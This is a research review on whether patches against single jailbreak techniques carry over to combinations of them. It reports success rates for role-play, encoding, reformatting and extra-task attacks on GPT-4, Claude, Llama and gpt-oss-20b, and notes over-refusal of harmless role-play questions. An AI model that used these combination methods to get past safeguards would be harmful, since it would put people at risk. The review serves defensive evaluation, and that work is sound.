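# Does patching individual jailbreak techniques protect against their combinations?

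## Jailbreaks, patches and how to test a combination

A jailbreak is an input written to make an AI language model give help that it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train them to refuse requests for help with, say, weapons or fraud, and users have looked for ways around that training since the first of these products came out. Most jailbreaks rely on a technique, which is a simple, reusable way of altering a request, such as asking the model to play a character or writing the request in a code. When developers learn of a technique, they usually change the model or its filters to stop it, which is called a patch. A combination applies two or more known techniques to the same request, and it is not obvious whether patches against the individual techniques also stop it. Research papers also call a technique a "primitive"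 or "mutator", and a combination a "composite", "compound" or "chain".

### Safety training and the ways round it

A language model first learns to predict text from a large and varied body of writing. After this it can discuss almost anything and has no settled habit of refusing. Safety training, which comes later, teaches that habit. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of data for it in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind strategy paper. Demonstrations pair harmful requests with refusals for the model to imitate. Preference comparisons pair a harmless answer with a harmful one and mark the harmless one as better, and training shifts the model towards such answers. Developers also include ordinary requests with helpful answers, because a model that refused everything would be harmless but useless. Too much training towards refusal causes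 over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

Shah and colleagues cite earlier work which found that most of the effect of safety training came from changes to the first few words of the model's response. They take this as a sign that attackers may get round the training easily.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) counts a jailbreak as successful when the attacker submits an altered version of a forbidden request and gets an on-topic answer to the original. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because an attack that fails once may work on the fifth try. A universal jailbreak is one attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Each study sets its own threshold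 for "most"; *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses 75%.

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sort the known techniques into seven families:

- Impersonation and fiction: the model plays a character, or the request sits inside a story, a game or a supposed research project.
- Privilege escalation: the user claims administrator rights, or asserts that the model is running without restrictions.
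- Persuasion: argument, appeals to authority, flattery, urgency or plain insistence.
- Cognitive overload: the request hides among other tasks, in a very long text, or in pieces that the model has to put together.
- Encoding and obfuscation: ciphers, misspellings, broken-up words and rewording.
- Goal conflict: a further instruction that the model can follow only by giving up its refusal.
- Data poisoning: misleading material planted in the conversation, such as invented examples of earlier compliance.

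Wei and colleagues also test reformatting, which asks for the answer in an unusual form such as structured data. They attribute the success of all these techniques to safety training, which conflicts with the model's other objectives and has narrower coverage than the rest of its training. Attackers already combine techniques from different families. Giarrusso and colleagues note that role-play in particular is often the base for a more elaborate attack.

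### What a patch changes

The most common way to patch a jailbreak is adversarial training. Developers search for inputs that jailbreak the model, pair each with the correct response, train the model on the pairs, and search again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on state-of-the-art models as almost ubiquitous.

A filter works separately from the model's own trained behavior. A classifier scores the user's request, the model's answer or both, and the system blocks whatever scores too high. The classifier can be another language model, or a small network that needs little compute and reads the main model's internal activations. Every filter's strictness can be adjusted, but a stricter filter blocks more harmless conversations.

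The third kind of patch is a change to the system instruction, the text that a developer places before every conversation. Adding a line about what to refuse takes minutes, but Shah and colleagues report that further training works better in practice. Some jailbreaks also tell the model to ignore earlier instructions.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. A patch may stop one wording, a whole technique, or the harmful request in any form. Timm and colleagues expect prompts copied word for word from public sources to do poorly because providers patch the exact texts that circulate widely, so they rewrote each prompt around the same underlying mechanism. Only a patch that stops the harmful request in any form would automatically protect against combinations.

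### Two questions, three baselines

Two questions are easy to confuse here. The synergy question is whether techniques A and B succeed together more often than we would expect from their separate success rates. The patch question is whether a patch that stops A alone and B alone also stops the two combined.

How well a combination of jailbreaks works on an unpatched model does not determine whether it will get past patches for the individual techniques. Suppose a developer trains one filter on readable role-play and another on encoded versions of plainly worded requests. An encoded role-play resembles neither set of examples, because the first contains only readable text and the second contains no role-play. The combination could therefore get past both filters even if it had never worked better than role-play alone on the unprotected model. Conversely, a combination might be very effective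 on an unpatched model but useless after patching, because training against role-play had taught the model to refuse any harmful request that comes with a persona, whatever other techniques it uses.

Synergy means that a combination succeeds more often than a stated baseline, which researchers can define in three ways. In an invented example, technique A succeeds 10% of the time and technique B succeeds 20% of the time.

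The best single technique gives a baseline of 20%, the lowest of the three. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses this baseline, counting a pair as synergistic only if it beats each of its parts. Drug researchers call it the highest single agent. According to *Analysis of drug combinations* (Foucquier and Guedj, 2015), beating it gives very limited evidence of synergy, except where one of the drugs has no effect at any concentration.

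The independence baseline is the success rate to expect if each technique worked or failed independently of the other. It equals 1 minus the product of the failure rates. A fails with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.8, so both fail with probability 0.72, and at least one works 28% of the time. A combination that succeeds on 25% of requests beats the best single technique by five points but falls three points short of the baseline, so a paper could present this result as a gain or as a disappointment. In drug research, the formula is called Bliss independence. Foucquier and Guedj point out that it assumes the two agents act in separate ways. That assumption is doubtful for two techniques that both work through a fictional frame.

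An attacker who didn't combine techniques would try each one in turn. To measure this, the researcher sends every request once with A and once with B, and counts a success if either works. The result depends on the two rates and on how much the successes overlap. With the invented rates, the total is 20% if B works on every request that A works on, and 30% if the two never work on the same request. *Drug Combinations*, another pharmacology review, gives a version of Bliss's formula for the cases in between, using a correlation *r* between susceptibility to the two agents. For the invented rates, the formula is 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 × (1 − *r*). Full correlation gives 20%, the rate of the best single technique, and zero correlation gives 28%, the independence baseline.

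Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) measured this total, which they call Union Coverage, in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. They put 100 harmful requests to Mistral-7B, a small open model, using three versions of an attack in which a second language model writes the jailbreak and refines it over several rounds. One version relied on role-play, one on logical argument and one on authority. After one round, the versions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests. At least one version succeeded on 48%, almost exactly the independence baseline of 48.9%. After three rounds, the individual rates were 53%, 55% and 69%, and the total was 88%, against a baseline of 93.4%, presumably because some requests were hard for all three versions.

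No prompt in that comparison merged the three approaches, but the total after three rounds was still 19 points above the best single version. A combination that beats its best part by 19 points may therefore give an attacker no advantage over trying the approaches in turn. Trying them in turn uses more attempts, however, so a fair comparison allows the combination just as many.

### The experiment that would answer the patch question

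None of the baselines involves a patch. To test one properly, a researcher would take three copies of the same model and leave one unpatched. They would train the "singles" copy on A and B separately and hold out the combination, meaning keep it out of training, to test generalization. They would train the "combination" copy on A, on B and on A with B, using the same total number of examples so that any advantage could not come from extra training data. They would then test all three copies on harmful requests that were in none of the training data, with an equal number of attempts in each of the three disguises. Harmless requests in the same disguises would serve as a control, showing over-refusal and whether the model can understand the combined disguise at all.

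Invented results might look like this:

| Copy of the model | A alone | B alone | A with B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unpatched | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Singles | 2% | 3% | 25% |
| Combination | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Training on the single techniques cut the combination's success rate from 60% to 25%, and training on the combination itself cut it to 4%. Training on the single techniques therefore achieved 35 of the 56 points of reduction that training on the combination did, or about five-eighths. The results for the unpatched copy alone would have been falsely reassuring, because 60% is below that copy's independence baseline of 70%. On the copy trained on the single techniques, the baseline is about 5%, and the combination succeeds five times as often. The result for one pair could be a fluke, so a researcher would want to hold out many pairs. The same design works for a filter or a system instruction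 if the researcher varies the filter's training data or the instruction's wording instead of the model's training.

In most studies of combined attacks, researchers take a finished model, find that a technique seldom works on it, infer that the developer has patched the technique, and then try combinations. This takes less work than retraining a model, and with commercial models there is often little choice, because outsiders cannot retrain them and rarely know what went into their training. Wei and colleagues reasoned this way about Claude v1.3, a 2023 model from Anthropic. Every role-play attack they tried on it had a success rate of 0%, and the model refused even a harmless control request in the same role-play frame, while other kinds of attack still worked. These results, together with hints in Anthropic's own publications, make a role-play patch likely.

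The inference is weaker elsewhere, because a technique can also have a low success rate if it never worked on that model or if the model could not follow the altered request. Without an unpatched copy for comparison, nobody can tell how much the patch reduced a combination's success rate.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose that patching individual techniques does not protect against their combinations, and that a developer has to patch each combination separately. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 techniques for their 2026 test of leading models. These form 2,211 unordered pairs (67 × 66 / 2) and 47,905 triples (67 × 66 × 65 / 6). With 100 training examples per combination, the pairs would need 221,100 examples and the triples almost 4.8 million. A 68th technique would add 67 pairs and 2,211 triples.

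Some of these combinations are useless because a model usually can't parse text that has gone through several encodings or similar transformations, so Timm and colleagues allow only one per attack. But an attack can use more than three techniques, and most techniques come in several versions. Twenty-one of the 67 are additions that an attacker can switch on or off independently, and these alone give 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, selections. Timm and colleagues put the number of valid variants at more than 100 million. Wei and colleagues suggested in 2023 that combinations might be the hardest attacks to defend against because there are so many of them.

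The count is worrying only if a defence must learn disguises one by one, which a defence that recognises the harmful request itself does not need to do. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a model to give a disguised request the same refusal as the direct one, on the grounds that a jailbreak changes the form of a request but not its harmful intent. Models do seem to recognise harmful requests when they are undisguised. Timm and colleagues asked four leading models to classify 360 harmful requests, and in 1,439 of the 1,440 cases the model labelled the request harmful or the system blocked it.

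The difficulty is recognising the request under the disguise, which again raises the question of whether patches for individual techniques protect against combinations. The consistency training used 100 harmful requests with jailbroken versions of each, and the test used 100 different requests in the same format. The test therefore measures protection for new requests, but not against a new technique or a held-out combination of familiar ones. A filter on the model's answers avoids part of the problem, since many disguises alter only the request. But an attacker can also ask for an encoded answer, and Wei and colleagues observe that a filter built on a model too weak to decode such text could not flag it.

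## GPT-4 and Claude in 2023: the first controlled comparison

In April and May 2023, Wei and colleagues tested single and combined attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. All three models are long out of date, so the success rates against them don't show how vulnerable current products are. The study still matters because later research on combinations uses its explanation of why jailbreaks work. Claude v1.3 is also an early example of a model whose developer had apparently patched a technique.

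### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues call cases where it can't do all three "competing objectives". For example, a user might ask the model to play a character who never refuses a request, then ask that character for help with a burglary. The instruction requires the model to stay in character and help, but its safety training calls for a refusal. Telling the model to start its answer enthusiastically creates a similar conflict, because refusals rarely follow enthusiastic openings in ordinary text. When the researchers replaced that opening with a neutral greeting, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%.

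The second cause, mismatched generalization, arises because safety training covers far fewer languages, codes and formats than a model learns from its huge body of training text. The model may therefore be able to read a harmful request written in a simple code without having learned to refuse requests in that code.

Mismatched generalization would also explain how a combination of jailbreak techniques could work even after each technique has been patched separately. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) later tested this hypothesis directly.

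### How the researchers tested the models

The researchers ran 29 attacks on the two OpenAI models and 28 on Claude. The remaining attack rewrites the system instruction, which Claude did not have. They also submitted every request unmodified as a control. The first set had 32 requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's own safety testing. The companies had used such examples to inform their safety training, which made these requests hard targets.

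GPT-4 generated the second set of requests. The researchers removed near-duplicates and any request that GPT-4 or Claude would answer without a jailbreak, which left 317 requests. They did not look at this set until they had finished collecting data, so they could not have tailored the attacks to it. Nobody outside the companies knew how much of the set resembled the models' training data.

Each model gave one answer per request, with random variation switched off. The researchers read each answer and labelled it as a refusal, a harmful on-topic answer, or unclear. The unclear label included cases where the model had misunderstood the request. They also applied every attack to a harmless question about a mythical creature, to see whether the model could still answer it.

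The labels ignored the quality of the answers. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) scored 37 jailbreaks on how specific and convincing the answers were, as well as on whether the model refused. The scores were usually much lower than the success rates in the papers that introduced the attacks, partly because the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals also tended to make the answers worse. The 2023 rates therefore show how often the models stopped refusing, and probably overstate how often an attacker would have received useful help.

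### Single techniques and combinations

These are the success rates on the 32 requests:

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Prescribed opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on refusal phrases | 25% | 16% |
| Encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Style rules (two versions) | 22%, 34% | 25%, 9% |
| Website format | 38% | 0% |
| Opening, ban and encoding | 56% | 66% |
| The same with style rules | 69% | 84% |
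| The same with style rules and website format | 94% | 81% |
| Best attack for each request | 100% | 100% |

Every combination succeeded more often than the best of its parts, but not always more often than expected if the parts worked independently. On GPT-4, the three parts of the smallest combination worked on 7, 8 and 11 of the 32 requests. If they had worked independently, at least one would have succeeded on about 62% of requests, slightly more than the combination's 56%. On Claude, the same calculation gives 47%, and the combination reached 66%. With only 32 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, so either difference could be due to chance. The four-part combination on Claude is better evidence that the techniques strengthen each other, because it succeeded on 84% of requests, compared with at most 60% expected if its parts worked independently.

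The clearest synergy is between two halves of what the researchers count as one technique, an encoding attack that encodes the request and also asks for an encoded answer. On Claude, encoding only the request never worked, and asking only for an encoded answer worked once in 32 attempts. Doing both worked 12 times, or 38%, compared with the 3% expected if the two halves worked independently. On GPT-4, the halves succeeded 9% and 6% of the time separately and 34% together, compared with an expected 15%. The researchers infer that the readable opening of an answer helps steer the model towards refusing. This fits the finding that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a response.

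The three strongest attacks went on to the larger set. With 95% confidence intervals, the results were:

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five-part combination | 93% ± 3 | 87% ± 4 |
| Four-part combination | 86% ± 4 | 89% ± 3 |
| Popular role-play attack | 86% ± 4 | 0% |
| At least one of the three | 96% | 99% |

The role-play attack contributed nothing to the 99% on Claude. The two combinations share four of their five parts, yet they rarely failed on the same request. Together they succeeded on almost exactly the share of requests expected if their failures were independent. If a patch had stopped only one of them, an attacker could have used the other, which worked nearly as well.

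By contrast, all three combinations succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 0% to 3% of requests, because the model couldn't decode them. It couldn't answer the harmless question in those disguises either. The low rates therefore reflect a lack of ability, and the popular role-play attack succeeded against the same model on 97% of requests.

### The role-play patch on Claude v1.3

Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack scored 0% on Claude, and that Claude refused even the harmless question in a role-play frame. Their detailed tables are less tidy. One of the four role-play attacks did sometimes work, and Claude answered the harmless question in two of the four frames:

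| Role-play attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | Did Claude answer the harmless question? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immoral character | 97% | 75% | 0% | No |
| Mode without rules | 78% | 53% | 0% | Yes |
| Mode without rules, plus a rant | 97% | 50% | 9% | Yes |
| Remorseless character | 66% | 0% | 0% | No |

A patch is still the most likely explanation for the results in Claude's column, especially since Anthropic advertised v1.3 as less susceptible to attacks. The two refusals of a harmless question suggest that Claude had learned to refuse some of the frames themselves, which led to over-refusal.

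The patch, if there was one, did little against other techniques. Claude gave harmful answers to 47% of requests hidden among unrelated tasks and to 59% of requests whose sensitive words were broken up. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked. The researchers conclude that targeted training is insufficient, which is clearly right when an attacker can switch techniques.

The three large combinations contained no role-play, so their success on Claude shows only that an attacker could leave out the patched technique. The role-play attacks are better evidence of whether the patch protected against combinations, because each joined a persona to further instructions and a prescribed way of marking or opening the answer. Claude gave harmful answers in only 3 of 128 attempts across the four attacks, and in none of the 317 attempts with the immoral character on the larger set. The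 protection therefore mostly held when role-play was present, but the added parts were weak against Claude anyway, as a prescribed opening alone scored 0%. Encoding did work on Claude, but nobody tried combining it with role-play.

The exception in the table comes closest to a direct test. The mode without rules never worked on its own, but adding a rant produced three successes in 32. We would expect this pattern if a patch fails against combinations, but three successes are too few to rely on. Even if the rant made no difference, all three would occur in the same condition, with or without the rant, about a quarter of the time.

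GPT-4's results show why a 0% success rate is weak evidence that a developer has patched a whole technique. The remorseless character never worked when the user supplied it, but it worked on 53% of requests when the researchers put the same instructions in the system prompt. OpenAI may have patched that particular text in user messages, or GPT-4 may have given more weight to the system prompt, but GPT-4 was not immune to role-play.

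The companies had not published their training data, and the researchers acknowledge that they could confirm their explanations only indirectly. They had no unpatched copy of Claude for comparison, and they did not test an earlier version, which would have differed in other ways too. So the results cannot show how much the role-play training achieved, or whether it also made some combinations less effective.

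### Does a more capable model resist better?

Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models and more data would not solve either problem by themselves. Competing objectives come from the training goal. The method used to train InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds, rewards answers that people prefer but penalises the model for moving too far from its original text predictions. A larger model faces the same trade-off. Mismatched generalization could get worse with scale, because each new ability gives attackers another way to phrase a request. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read encoded requests, but GPT-4 could, and it gave harmful answers to a third of them. The researchers suggested that GPT-5 might be able to follow a simple letter-substitution cipher that GPT-4 could not follow reliably.

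OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, acquired that ability before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) includes an example in which a user sends o1 a request in the same cipher, with instructions much like those in the 2023 attack. The model decodes the request, recognises the trick, checks the request against OpenAI's policy and declines. OpenAI had trained o1 on the text of its safety rules and on how to reason about them. This is a single example chosen by the developer, so it doesn't show how often o1 refuses such attacks, and o1 may have met similar ones in training. But it does show that a new ability can also help a model apply its safety training.

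More capable models give attackers more disguises that work. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on science questions using 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers. Claude Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. Under the jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. Longer disguises lowered scores more, so stacking techniques still makes answers worse, but the effect shrinks as models improve. These figures measure the quality of answers under a disguise, not how often the models refuse.

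Most of the evidence on refusals supports the claim about scale. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models' safeguards, compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance in a public attack competition. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) says resistance rose slightly with ability and attributes most of the progress to companies' investment in safeguards. Experts needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading model and over 7 hours to jailbreak another released six months later. Models from the same generation still differed widely in 2026, when two of four leading models resisted every attack and the other two did not (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

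Size also predicts little about resistance among small models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covers seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and finds that the larger ones were not reliably more resistant. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports a negligible correlation between size and average attack success. Larger models did worse against two attacks written in meaningful language, which the paper attributes to better comprehension. The same explanation applies to GPT-3.5 Turbo's apparent immunity to encoding.

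Scale does help in combination with other things. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) finds that larger models learn from fewer examples in adversarial training but need more computing power for the same gain. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. The attackers' success rate dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A stronger model is therefore safer against a fixed attacker, but attackers can also get stronger models.

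The 2023 argument did not consider time to reason, which is another kind of scale. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave two OpenAI models more time to reason without training them against the attacks. Attacks succeeded less often where the rule was unambiguous. Results were mixed on realistic harmful requests, because attackers often found a wording that did not clearly break the rules. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning makes a model less robust if attackers can see the intermediate steps.

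Wei and colleagues also concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because simpler filters can be too weak to decode what they check. They called this safety-capability parity. AISI was still warning about weaker monitoring models in 2025.

Parity does not require a second model of equal size. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a small filter that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, it performed nearly as well as separate language models trained as filters. The filter has almost no ability of its own and relies on the protected model's processing of the request. It can therefore benefit when the model learns to read a new code, provided the harmful meaning appears in the activations in a form the filter can detect.

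## Two studies in which combinations succeeded where single techniques mostly failed

The jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues collected in 2023 became much less effective within two years. For every request in the first set, at least one of them had worked on Claude v1.3. In *StructTransform* (2025), Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues tried 29 such attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a different set of requests, and at least one attack worked on only 34.0% of them. But a new combination of three techniques succeeded on 93.7%. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), Haruhi Shida, Koo Imai and Keigo Kansa reported a similar increase, from 14.3% to 71.4%, on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

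Both papers conclude that training against individual techniques carries over poorly to combinations. Neither team retrained a model to check this.

### Eight formats against Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Yoosuf and colleagues mainly study reformatting that puts both the request and the answer into a formal notation, such as a data format or a query language. They used another language model, DeepSeek V3, to do the rewriting. For the combinations, they added one kind of encoding and one role-play scenario, which they chose because it suited the formats.

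The 159 requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Each reformatting attack had up to ten attempts at each request, and one success was enough. A language model trained for the purpose judged the answers. On a sample of 100 answers it counted 62 successes, while two human reviewers counted 63 and 56. The agreement between the model and each reviewer was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.64 and 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Errors of that size could blur a difference of a few points, but not the largest differences in these results for Claude:

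| Format | Success alone | Attempts refused, alone | Success with encoding and role-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 17.0% | 81.0% | 93.7% |
| B | 88.7% | 7.9% | 96.9% |
| C | 82.4% | 20.0% | 96.9% |
| D | 12.6% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| E | 14.5% | 80.8% | 67.3% |
| F | 27.7% | 57.2% | 69.8% |
| G (invented) | 9.4% | 83.8% | 48.4% |
| H (invented) | 23.3% | 72.0% | 61.6% |

Adding encoding and role-play to format A raised the number of successful requests from 27 to 149. Allowing ten attempts per request explains little of this increase, since the same combination had a success rate of roughly 80% with only one attempt. Adding them to format B raised the number only from 141 to 154, so an attacker who knew about format B had little need to combine it with other techniques.

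For Claude, Yoosuf and colleagues give no results for role-play alone, encoding alone, the two together, or a format with only one of them. The independence baseline therefore can't be calculated exactly, but it would reach 93.7% only if encoding and role-play succeeded on 92% of requests without format A. That is implausible, because 29 attacks on the same model, some of them combinations themselves, reached 34.0% between them. The synergy is therefore probably real, but these results don't show whether it needed all three techniques.

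It is also unclear whether a patch caused format A's low success rate. Yoosuf and colleagues suggest that it did poorly alone because earlier collections of jailbreaks had included it, which would have let developers train against it. Claude refused format A often and format B rarely, which fits that explanation. But Claude also refused most attempts in formats G and H, which no developer could have trained against because language models invented them for the study. Claude may have recognised harmful requests in many notations as long as the words stayed readable. In that case, the combinations worked because encoding hid the words, and the history of each format mattered less.

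The researchers reached the commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other companies' servers. The model's developer, the server's operator and OpenRouter could each apply filters, and the researchers did not know which filters were active. Some of the resistance to single techniques may therefore have come from filters rather than Claude's training.

### What each technique added on Llama 3.2-90B

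Yoosuf and colleagues tested the parts separately on only one model, Meta's Llama 3.2-90B. The table compares the results with the independence baseline:

| Attack | Independence baseline | Success rate | Attempts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play | – | 17.5% | 84.4% |
| Encoding | – | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Format A | – | 78.6% | 19.4% |
| Role-play and encoding | 22% | 36% | 50.7% |
| Format A and encoding | 80% | 91% | 1.3% |
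| Format A and role-play | 82% | 78.5% | 21.9% |
| All three | 83% | 94.3% | 0% |

Both pairs that include encoding beat the baseline, by 14 and 11 points. With 159 requests, gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. Format A with role-play scored about 4 points below the baseline, which could easily be due to chance, and did no better than format A alone.

Encoding alone rarely worked on Llama, even though the model rarely refused encoded requests. According to Yoosuf and colleagues, it tended to decode the request without going on to answer it. A format supplies the missing instruction, because it gives the model something to fill in. Encoding hides the request, which would explain why refusals of format A fell from 19.4% to 1.3% when the researchers added encoding. The two techniques probably make up for each other's weaknesses, much as encoding the request and encoding the answer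 did on Claude v1.3.

This kind of synergy is weak evidence about patches. The 5.4% success rate for encoding doesn't show that Meta had trained Llama to resist it, because an attempt also fails if the model decodes the request and then stops, which is not a refusal. Role-play is more likely to have been patched, since Llama refused 84.4% of those attempts. But Llama also refused 92.5% of the plain requests, so it may have been refusing the request inside the role-play rather than the role-play itself.

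Combining techniques sometimes made attacks less effective. On GPT-4o, format B alone succeeded on 96.2% of requests, but adding encoding and role-play lowered this to 90.6%. On Llama, the same additions cut format G's success rate from 71.1% to 38.4%, largely because the model could not understand the resulting prompts. Yoosuf and colleagues had also picked techniques that looked promising. In a later test of every pair among twelve techniques, most pairs gained nothing.

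OpenAI's o1 resisted the attacks better than the other models did. The first combination succeeded on 46.5% of requests, and three more attacks on the remaining requests brought the total to 77.9%. To save money, the researchers did not run the single techniques on o1, so it is unknown how much combining techniques contributed.

Yoosuf and colleagues infer that each combination may need its own safety training. Their results are compatible with that, but also with a remedy that requires less training. If encoding accounted for most of the combinations' success, training a model to apply its safety rules to whatever it decodes might stop many of them at once.

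### Seven harm categories on gpt-oss-20b

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before answering and, like o1, was trained to reason about safety rules. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes it as relatively robust to known jailbreaks, although it is weaker than the company's o4-mini at stopping users from overriding the system instruction. An independent probe, *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025), reports a jailbreak rate of 3.3% before its new attacks and 44.4% with them.

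Shida and colleagues combined reformatting, role-play and an extra task for the model to complete alongside its answer. They reported these results:

| Techniques | Successful categories | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reformatting | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Reformatting and role-play | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Role-play and extra task | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Reformatting and extra task | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
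| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

The researchers prepared ten prompts in each of seven categories of harm, such as fraud and malware. They define the success rate as the share of responses with harmful content, but their table counts categories instead, so its percentages are multiples of one-seventh. They do not say how many of the ten prompts had to work for a category to count as a success.

The jump from 14.3% to 71.4% is therefore a difference of four categories. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.10. If the single technique and the combination were equally effective, a difference this large would still occur about one time in ten. Fisher's test treats the two sets of categories as unrelated, but both attacks were tested on the same seven. A paired test would give a p-value of at least 0.125. Results for the 70 individual prompts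 would have been much more informative.

Shida and colleagues write that each technique has only limited effect alone, but they give a result for just one of them, reformatting, which succeeded 14.3% of the time. For role-play attacks in general, they cite success rates of 10–20%. If the two techniques worked independently, at least one would succeed in 23–31% of attempts. The observed rate for the combination, 28.6%, lies within that range, so this pair shows no sign of synergy.

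Combining reformatting with the extra task may show synergy. Without synergy, the extra task would have to work alone in about two-thirds of the categories to explain the pair's 71.4% success rate. That seems unlikely, because the extra task worked in only three of the seven categories when combined with role-play. But the researchers didn't test the extra task alone, and with only seven categories, even a clear pattern could be due to chance.

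Adding role-play to this pair did not help, as the attack still succeeded in five categories. Shida and colleagues report that success rises with the number of techniques. This is true on average, since the three pairs have a mean success rate of 47.6%, but an attacker would use the best pair.

### Does combining tasks overload safety reasoning?

Shida and colleagues attribute their results to overload. They argue that a model's capacity for reasoning is limited, and that following several demanding instructions at once leaves too little of it for checking whether a request is safe. They also see the results as support for mismatched generalization.

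The two explanations make different predictions. If overload is the cause, a harmless and familiar task should also weaken refusals, and a harder task should weaken them more. If the cause is mismatched generalization, meaning the combination is unlike anything in the safety training, even an easy combination could work, and training on examples of it should help without giving the model more room to reason.

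Shida and colleagues did not vary the difficulty of the extra task or compare it with another task of equal difficulty, so they could not tell these explanations apart. A proper test would keep the harmful request and its disguise the same and change only the difficulty of an accompanying harmless task. It would also measure performance on harmless questions to confirm that the task strains the model.

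*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) used a matched design of this kind, but measured accuracy on reasoning problems. Five small open models were given a second task, such as arithmetic or counting keywords, alongside each problem. The second task lowered average accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points, while scrambling the order of the information lowered accuracy by up to 34 points. If other models respond similarly, a small extra task would have to disturb safety reasoning far more than ordinary reasoning to produce a jump like the one on gpt-oss-20b.

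Several teams have measured refusals under load, but with less control over what else changed. Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi (2024), in *Cognitive Overload Attack*, put increasingly demanding tasks before a harmful request and found that more attacks succeeded as the load rose. But they also disguised the request, and they counted successes cumulatively, so the total could never fall. The attack in *Harnessing Task Overload for Scalable Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) weakened refusals but barely affected performance on harmless tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the overload explanation unless safety checks fail first.

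*Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the largest effect, in a comparison of short, single-goal prompts with long, multi-part ones. With the long prompts, refusals fell from 21.5% to 4.0% on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and from 29.2% to 0.6% on a 32-billion-parameter one. Length, structure and the number of tasks changed together, so any of them could be responsible. The larger model also lost more of its refusals, although we would expect the opposite if the cause were simply limited capacity.

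Irrelevant text is another kind of load, but it seems to do little harm to refusals. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated documents or old chats before jailbreak prompts. On gpt-oss-120b, a larger version of gpt-oss-20b, refusals fell from 82% to 76% with documents and to 80% with chats. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, they rose from 38% to 49% with documents and to 43% with chats. The same kinds of text did impair both models on other tasks, lowering their average scores by 9% to 24%. These results count against a general overload effect more than against the specific one that Shida and colleagues propose, because ignoring irrelevant text may be easier than completing an extra task.

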